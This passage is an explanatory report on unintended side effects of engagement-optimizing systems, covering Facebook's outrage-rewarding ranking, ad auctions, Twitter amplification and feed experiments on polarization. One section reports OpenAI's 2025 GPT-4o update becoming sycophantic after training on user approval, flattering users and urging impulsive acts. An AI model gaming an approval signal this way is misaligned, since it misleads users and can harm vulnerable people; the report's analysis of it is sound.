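In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had lost traffic and had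 a commercial interest in a different formula, but he was also giving an unflattering account of his own company's behaviour.

By November, Facebook's researchers had their own evidence. A memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts attracted more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. Its author predicted that some publishers would exploit this to the detriment of their audiences. A team of data scientists, citing Peretti's complaints, wrote that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on public posts, including those about politics and news. From about this point, some Facebook employees foresaw the use of outrage as a strategy.

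Outsiders could see signs of it too. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) summarizes figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Engagement was 50 percent higher in early 2019 than in 2018. Stories about abortion, religion and guns were prominent, and "angry" was the leading reaction to politics. The article notes that such stories might have risen regardless of the ranking.

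In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Many parties, including some that had turned negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

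The Polish figure, the most quoted number in the case, is one unnamed team's estimate of its own output, and a party that has started running attacks has a reason to blame someone else. Outside data only partly support the parties' account. The analytics firm Sotrender studied public posts by Poland's main parties for a Washington Post report, also carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). It found that a mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, and that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterwards, as the parties had complained. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, while Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and its founder, Dominik Batorski, warned that much of the parties' online fighting took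 place elsewhere.

There is therefore stronger evidence that people changed what they shared than that parties changed what they wrote. Nobody has isolated how much of either change came from the ranking, and the country was already bitterly divided over abortion and its relations with the EU.

### Why testing on users could not show it

The new ranking could show Facebook users more angry posts, either by promoting those that already existed or by leading publishers and political parties to write more of them. An ordinary A/B test can detect the first effect, as long as someone counts the angry posts that users see.

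A test on a small share of users cannot detect how a new ranking changes what political parties write. Suppose the new ranking gives a party's attacks on its opponents 50 percent more views, and the test covers 1 percent of users. During the test, total views of each attack rise by only 0.5 percent, so the party's staff notice nothing. After the launch, views rise by 50 percent and the staff begin to write more attacks, but the test is already over. Keeping some users on the old ranking would not help, because the new attacks reach both groups, as with the publishers' provocative posts in the invented example.

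Facebook could have measured the metric's effect on what political parties wrote by launching it in some countries before others and comparing the parties' posts. Instead, it learned about the effect by talking to the parties more than a year after the launch. This feedback was slow and came from people with interests of their own.

### Fixes made and refused

Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. In April 2019 one suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which are posts seen by someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. The team later concentrated on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were predicted to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear high in a user's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it after the user reshared it.

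In early tests, weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of post. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think they could "go broad". She added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

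This is Stepanov's account of a meeting, not Zuckerberg's own words. If it is accurate, Zuckerberg knew about the side effect and had a change available that reduced it, but he declined to apply the change widely if it lowered the metric too much. In that case, he knowingly left the wider formula alone, whereas he seems not to have expected the side effect at the 2018 launch.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts meant that software had to recognize those posts first. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a later test, notes that the software missed a lot of civic content in many countries at risk of violence. The plan was to remove the downstream term from all posts in most of those countries for a month, with 3 percent of users split among three possible remedies and 1 percent as a control group. Staff would count inflammatory posts and misinformation as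 well as MSI, so this test would measure the side effect.

In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of an "angry" reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and other low-quality posts, and some staff proposed cutting the value of several emoji. Managers dropped a worldwide version of the proposal at the last minute. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and in September of that year it set "angry" to zero. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

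Facebook could also halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, but this remedy failed when the original score was very high. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

Most of the people who found the problems could not decide the weights. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, wrote that executives had built large social science teams because they believed that knowing what was wrong would lead to change, but that those teams had run into the power of the growth and policy teams. Some staff also opposed changes on principle. When colleagues discussed a finding that extreme parties got more emotional responses, one objected to judging parties by their place on the ideological spectrum, since all of them were legal.

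### Facebook's defence

Facebook rejected the idea that its metric had divided people. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson told reporters. In a fuller statement, included in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021), the company said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that research showed interacting with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that Facebook couldn't be the chief cause of polarization because polarization wasn't rising everywhere Facebook was popular. In 2023 the company also cited experiments on feeds during the 2020 US election. Clegg (2023) wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that these experiments found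 little sign that the company's main features alone cause harmful polarization.

Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook pushed angry content for profit "deeply illogical", since advertisers do not want to appear beside such content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that Facebook had an integrity team because people will find ways to exploit any optimization. Lever also objected to lists of the posts with the most reactions and comments, because those numbers do not measure how many people saw a post.

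Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied to the Journal in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He denied that the company commissioned research and then ignored inconvenient findings, and he accused the newspaper of selecting quotations so that difficult questions seemed to have one right answer. He argued that Facebook's decision not to adopt all of its researchers' proposals proved nothing, because some would have done more harm to other important goals than they were worth.

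Much of this is persuasive. The documents do not show that Facebook wanted outrage, and a metric introduced in 2018 can't have started divisions older than the company. But the data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for negativity, which could be true even if Facebook was right about polarization in general. Clegg's point about trade-offs applies to the fix that Zuckerberg limited. Facebook's later experience suggests that the trade-off was real, although the memo describes the downside as a loss of MSI, the metric whose side effects were in dispute.

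### Political ranking after 2020

In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show people less politics. That August, in a growing number of tests, it began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Stepanov and Gupta announced the changes in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021). Stepanov had taken the broader proposal to Zuckerberg the year before. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of ranking by engagement outweighed the benefits. In July 2022 the company, by then called Meta, applied the reduction worldwide.

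Meta had gone further than its announcements suggested. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a January 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that Meta had removed those predictions entirely from the ranking of civic posts and accepted the resulting fall in usage. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board had also chosen the most drastic option their staff offered, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

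The new policy also had side effects. Views of established news publishers fell by more than views of outlets that users trusted less, probably because established publishers cover more of the sensitive topics. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* reports that engagement fell by 40 to 60 percent for outlets such as CNN and Fox News. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The share of US users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60 percent. An internal presentation had predicted part of this. Facebook could control how much political content users saw, but the presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting and objected mainly to the divisive and false parts of it.

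In 2023 Meta gave more weight to surveys that asked whether posts were informative or worth people's time, and in 2024 it began to offer Facebook users a setting for political content. In January 2025 the company said it would bring back political content for people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). Under Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, the company treats political posts more like any others and may recommend them from accounts a user does not follow. The policy gives no weights, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much a predicted comment on a political post now counts.

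Since October 2026, Facebook users have also been able to add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Users tired of political parties' attacks could try asking for fewer of them, but the parties will have little reason to write differently unless a great many of their readers do the same.

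## Four other systems whose effects surprised their operators

Facebook's staff did not foresee that publishers and political parties would change how they wrote to suit the 2018 ranking. But a forecast can also fail when nobody is adapting to the metric. A Chinese video platform's recommender learned something new from a campaign encouraging people to go to bed. Bids from unrelated advertisers helped determine who saw a job advertisement on Facebook. Twitter measured a political effect of its ranking but could not explain it. OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on users' approval, and the chatbot flattered them.

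### A reminder to go to bed

In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that users in the campaign spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than users outside it, and 2.18 percent more time overall. The campaign therefore raised the platform's main business metric, time on the app, during the hours when the company wanted it to fall.

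The platform had randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign and kept the rest on the standard ranking. From 29 April to 6 May, the software added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder clips whenever a user in the campaign opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a clip had appeared in that user's feed, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

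Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group. Only 18.5 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, as did 2.3 percent of the control group, because the ordinary ranking sometimes picked one. If the reminders account for the whole difference between the groups, people who received one because of the campaign almost doubled their night-time use. The effect outlasted the reminders. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

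Luo and colleagues favour *forced exploration* as the explanation. If a recommender underestimates how much a person likes celebrity videos, it shows her few of them, so her responses have little chance to correct the estimate. The bonus led the recommender to show a celebrity clip to people who would not otherwise have received one. Many of them responded well, and the software then changed what it recommended to them, even after the bonus had ended.

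The feeds did change in roughly this way. Over the next eight weeks, games made up a 3.9 percent larger share of recommended videos than in the control group (about 4.07 percent of the feed instead of 3.92), and anime a 2.5 percent larger share. Books lost 2.4 percent of their share and cars 1.8 percent. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity videos had already been getting. People watched live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not select, as much as before, so they probably hadn't just come to like the app more.

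Luo and colleagues also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, which would have made people especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the software offered them. But people watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to celebrities. This suggests that the software had become better at picking videos within each category.

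The evidence for forced exploration is still indirect, because it comes from people's feeds and not from the model that produced them. The share of celebrity videos rose only 0.6 percent after the campaign, much less than that of games. Luo and colleagues predicted the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates fit that prediction but are too small to distinguish from chance. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so some of the change in people's feeds could be a result of staying up late rather than a cause of it.

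The engineers could have predicted that the software would learn something from any unfamiliar video, but not which users had an unmet taste for celebrity videos, because the software lacked the data to show this. The platform also recorded night-time use, so it could have seen the rise within days, though a test that ended with the campaign would have missed the part that lasted. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover what people want, but acknowledge that this conflicts with getting people to sleep.

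### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a maximum price per click, and software then enters the advertisement in an auction each time someone in that audience loads a page. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advertisement for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It read "Information about STEM careers" and targeted men and women over 18 in each of 191 countries. This was a field test without randomization, but Facebook reported the results by age and sex.

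Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a gap of 28 percent. Among people aged 35 to 44 the gap was 45 percent. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, at a rate of 0.167 percent against 0.131 percent, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. There was also no shortage of women on the site. They made up 54 percent of Facebook's American users, and they liked and commented more than men did. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software might have learned local prejudice, and found no clear relation between the gap and women's schooling, employment or legal equality in each country.

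They concluded that the most likely cause was that advertisers pay more to reach women. Suppose the careers website will pay up to 20 cents for anyone's click, while a clothing shop will pay 15 cents for a man's and 25 cents for a woman's. If nothing else differs, the website wins the auction for the man and loses the one for the woman. After many such auctions, mostly men have seen the careers advertisement, although neither advertiser wanted that and the software only selected the highest bid.

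The website's bills did not show this, because it paid only for the auctions it won. It paid an average of 12.086 cents for a man's click and 12.087 cents for a woman's. But the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers were about 5 cents higher for women. Data from a separate retailer suggest why other companies might pay more. Women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy something.

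This evidence is suggestive, as Lambrecht and Tucker say, because they could not observe the auctions that the website lost and don't know how Facebook calculated its recommended bids. But similar advertisements on Google's network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men. The gap was widest on Instagram, with 9,595 showings to men and 1,560 to women. A woman's click there cost $1.74 and a man's 95 cents, although men on Instagram were also more likely to click, which may have widened the gap in showings.

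Facebook had all the information needed to foresee the imbalance. Its staff could look up how much it cost to advertise to women, and they knew that the software optimized for low-cost clicks. The website's report showed that more men than women had seen the advertisement, but by default Facebook gave the website only an average recommended bid for the whole audience. The clothing shop in the example would know nothing about the careers advertisement. In a 2018 version of the paper, Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator who read the code would probably have found only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down. To predict the effect, the regulator would also have needed to know what other advertisers were bidding.

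The obvious way to reach women and men equally is to run a separate campaign for each, with its own budget. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook refused the advertisement because its rules against discrimination did not allow job advertisements to exclude either sex.

### Political amplification on Twitter

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by predicted engagement in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a random 4 percent of users who had the ranked timeline. According to The Conversation, the control group contained about 11.6 million users and the ranked group about 46.5 million. Many of the accounts were dormant, but nearly two million people in the control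 group used Twitter every day.

Huszár and colleagues collected tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given party. If 3 percent of the control group and 6 percent of the ranked group saw one, the party's *amplification* would be 100 percent. In six countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167 percent for Canada's Conservatives and 43 percent for its Liberals, and 176 percent for Britain's Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

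However, when Huszár and colleagues examined politicians individually, they found no significant relation between party and amplification. A party's amplification can differ from that of its politicians because their audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in the same party each reach 10 people in the control group and 20 in a ranked group of the same size, so each has an amplification of 100 percent. Suppose also that they reach the same 10 people in the control group. If they reach the same 20 people in the ranked group, the party's amplification is also 100 percent. If they each reach 20 different people there, the party's audience grows from 10 to 40, and its amplification is 300 percent. The results therefore show that right-wing parties reached more people, but not that the software favoured politicians for being right-wing.

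Twitter published these findings in October 2021 without explaining their cause. Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a director of software engineering at Twitter, who wrote that establishing why the pattern occurred was "significantly more difficult" than establishing what it was. Twitter said in its announcement, quoted by SlashGear, that it needed to analyse the cause before deciding "what, if any, changes are required".

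Researchers have since proposed several causes. Days after the announcement, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics suggested in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) that the software was counting ridicule as engagement. The center compared how often people replied to or quoted tweets by members of Congress with how often they simply retweeted them. A high ratio of replies and quotes to retweets usually means that people are attacking a tweet. Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, two Democratic senators who had blocked their own party's bills, had the highest ratios, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. The center warned that this did not prove that hostile replies caused the amplification, and its data covered only the United States.

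Another possibility is that the ranking gives people more of what they already agree with. *Auditing the audits* (2024) tested this by simulating the timelines of 6,363 French accounts, ranked by the predicted chance of a like or a retweet. The ranking again favoured the right across all the accounts, but separating users by their politics showed that it mostly promoted politicians close to each user's own views. Far-left users, for example, saw 42 percent more tweets from Communist legislators than on a chronological timeline, and 31 percent fewer from President Macron's centrist party. Such a ranking can help one side overall without any preference between left and right, if its effect is stronger among that side's supporters.

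The simulation is much simpler than Twitter's software, and one of its results doesn't fit the basic explanation. Far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups were hostile to elites. A smaller study of real timelines, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, supports part of the explanation. Among 51 far-left volunteers, the ranking increased the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by about 22 percent, though with so few people the true figure could be from 5 to 43 percent.

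Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the ranked and chronological timelines of the same real users after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, a technology news site, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. It also reports that accounts that posted more "agitating" material were more visible. This suggests the software was responding to how people posted. But Musk did not own Twitter in 2020, and the verification rules had changed by the time of this study, so it can't show what caused the pattern Huszár and colleagues found.

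Twitter could have looked for this pattern much earlier. It had maintained the two groups since June 2016 and had used the differences between them to improve its ranking, but comparing parties also required someone to sort tweets by party. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because people in the control group see tweets shared by users with ranked timelines. Huszár and colleagues think this probably makes their figures understate the effect.

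Twitter could have removed the difference by switching the ranking off for everyone, but the old timeline also favours some people, those who post often. To reduce the difference while keeping the ranking, engineers would have needed to know whether to change how the software treats replies, like-minded posts or something else.

### A chatbot trained on approval

OpenAI trains its chatbot ChatGPT partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The combined score serves as the target metric. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model, a version of GPT-4o, became *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*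 (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

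An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. Suppose two teams each propose a change that gives approval a weight of 0.3, and each tests its own change alone and sees no problem. Together, the changes raise the weight to 0.6, and the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

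OpenAI also tested the finished update before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. These results could not reveal the problem, because users' approval was part of what had produced the flattery. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

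Of the four effects, this was the easiest to foresee. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had already discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, but they did not expect it from this update. They had also not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that made flattery more dangerous. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 500 million and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

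The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not working as intended. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This removed the flattering model but could not undo anything people had done on its advice.

OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves updates. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgment, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. These promises did not end public concern about how chatbots affect vulnerable people. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare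 the company's statements with its actions, prompted by a news report about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

### How soon anyone noticed

In all four cases the result depended on something outside the setting the operator had chosen: users' undiscovered tastes, rival bids, the behaviour of politicians and their audiences, or people's liking for agreement. But the operators already had the relevant data or could have collected it before launch, unlike the engineer in the two-variable model, whose records could never reveal the side effect.

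| System | What the software was raising | What surprised people | How soon the effect came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese video platform | Time on the app | Sleep reminders increased night use | Usage records could show it within the eight-day campaign, but its persistence took weeks to measure |
| Facebook's advertising auction | Clicks for the money spent | More men than women saw a job advertisement | The advertiser's report showed it, and Lambrecht and Tucker posted their analysis in October 2016 |
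| Twitter's timeline | Predicted engagement | Right-wing parties gained more reach | Twitter published it in October 2021, over five years after setting up the control group |
| ChatGPT | A score that included users' approval | The model flattered people | Staff recognized it two days after the full release |

The delays depended partly on what users could see. Someone whom ChatGPT praises for a foolish plan can notice the praise and post a screenshot. But a woman who is never shown a job advertisement doesn't know she missed it, and a Twitter user can't tell from one timeline which party the ranking helps across a whole country. To find effects like these, someone has to think of the right comparison and then make it across large groups of people.

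As in the model, though, the target metrics did not reveal the side effects. Both effects even improved the metrics, because flattery increased approval and late nights increased time on the app.

These cases probably make discovery look quicker than it usually is, because they include only effects that someone eventually found. Even the effect that took longest to find was discovered because Twitter had kept a control group for years and then let researchers study it and publish the results.

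## Whether a side effect can be steered once it is measured

When Twitter announced that its ranking gave right-wing parties more reach, it knew the size of the side effect but not how to change it. Measuring a side effect helps engineers control it only if they can find an adjustment that moves it in the direction they want. To find adjustments that reduce political hostility, several teams have changed the feeds of randomly chosen people and asked them how they feel about their political opponents. These experiments also test whether ranking for engagement causes the hostility.

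Most of them measure *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

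### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran three experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and the third showed people less from sources that shared their politics. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by NYU's CSMaP, explains that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

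*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But none of the three changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a podcast episode with one of the researchers. If that is true in general, engagement ranking was raising the time people spent on Facebook without making them more hostile. The second premise of the argument about engineers, that raising the metric causes the side effect, would then be false for hostility, and there would be no side effect to control.

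However, Facebook's ranked feed was unusual that autumn. From about the start of November, Meta made 63 emergency changes ("break glass" measures) to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible. Critics of the study calculated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, according to University College Dublin, where one of them works. Meta reversed the changes the following March. For part of the experiment, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranking that showed less untrustworthy news than Facebook's usual one. The editor of *Science*, which had published the study, decided it needed no correction but worried about people citing it before the next election. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims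 It Isn't Polarizing*.

This criticism makes the null result weaker evidence about ordinary engagement ranking. It also suggests that Meta had considerable control over the spread of misinformation, since its staff set out to reduce it and succeeded. It does not show whether they could have reduced hostility in the same way.

### What engagement ranking selects

A ranked feed might be full of angry posts only because its reader follows angry people. To separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the reader follows, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every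 tweet.

The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Among political tweets, the ranked ones sounded much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. So the ranking added hostility beyond what people had chosen by following certain accounts, and they didn't seem to want it. People answered these questions immediately after reading each tweet, so their feelings may not have lasted.

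Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that targeted what people say they want instead of engagement. They ranked the twenty or so tweets each person had seen by whether that person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Switching to this target might therefore have its own side effect of showing people less of what their opponents think.

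A small change removed most of this problem. Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostile tweets became much less common and readers no longer saw more from their own side. They could make this correction because they had measured hostility separately from people's preferences. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform choosing from thousands might get a different result.

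### Switching the ranking on

If engagement ranking selects hostile posts, it is puzzling that people's attitudes didn't change when researchers switched it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or chronological feed, assigned at random. Some therefore stayed on the feed they already used, while others switched.

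Of these users, 1,206 had been on the chronological feed. Among those who moved to the ranked feed, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The other 3,759 had been on the ranked feed, and moving to the chronological one made no significant difference to their engagement or views.

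Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Twelve percent of those who had moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off doesn't make anyone unfollow those accounts, so their posts keep appearing. Meta's users had also been using ranked feeds before researchers removed the ranking. The side effect may continue after its cause is removed, as in the two-variable model, in which publishers copied one another.

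The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Their experiment also doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted the conservative shift, so it may not have been a side effect. As at Meta, they found no effect on affective polarization, whether people switched the ranking on or off.

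Audits of YouTube have a similar difficulty. Critics accused its recommendations of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to ever more extreme videos. As Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube have also found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. These findings count against the claim that the software radicalizes people who had no interest in extreme videos. But they don't rule out the recommender's influence, because a person may have subscribed to a channel after the recommender introduced her to it. An audit that treats the subscription as her own free choice would miss the recommender's part in it.

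### Demoting hostile posts

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and their effects on people's attitudes might have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead left X's ranking in place and moved only the posts they thought were causing hostility.

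The researchers reordered participants' feeds without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11 percent of the posts in participants' feeds. The server then returned the posts in a new order.

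The 1,256 people who completed the study used their normal feeds for three days, then spent a week in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that fitted the participant's politics, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the national trend. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. But feelings moved in the direction the team had predicted in both experiments, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The results also support the claim that hostile posts cause hostility,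 which matters because engagement ranking selects more of them.

The researchers could choose the direction of the effect, but they couldn't have aimed for a particular temperature. Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91 percent, while inserting extra ones raised it by only 23 percent, yet the two changes in temperature were about the same size. The inserted posts may have been more powerful because they all took the reader's side, or the estimates may be too rough to compare. Without knowing how the effect depends on the number of posts, an engineer who wanted half the warming wouldn't know how many to demote.

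The effect on engagement was small. In the first version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who received cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes. The drop may have been small partly because hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts.

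X's staff apparently steered a similar side effect themselves. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to a study that had found X's ranking favoured "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Bier wrote that the largest cause was the model that predicts replies, because angry replies led people to see more such posts. The previous month, X had multiplied the prediction's influence by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If so, X's staff knew the cause, wanted less of the effect, and saw it fall when they made their change, which would count as control on almost any account. But this is the company's version, and in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), the reporter remarked that their own feed suggested otherwise.

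### Five rankers on three platforms

Piccardi's team tested one idea on one platform for a week, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five ideas on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues chose three of the ranking programs through a competition and added two of their own. Like Piccardi's team, they used a browser extension, which altered the first few dozen items that each site sent to a person's desktop computer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five programs or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

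| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Fell, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
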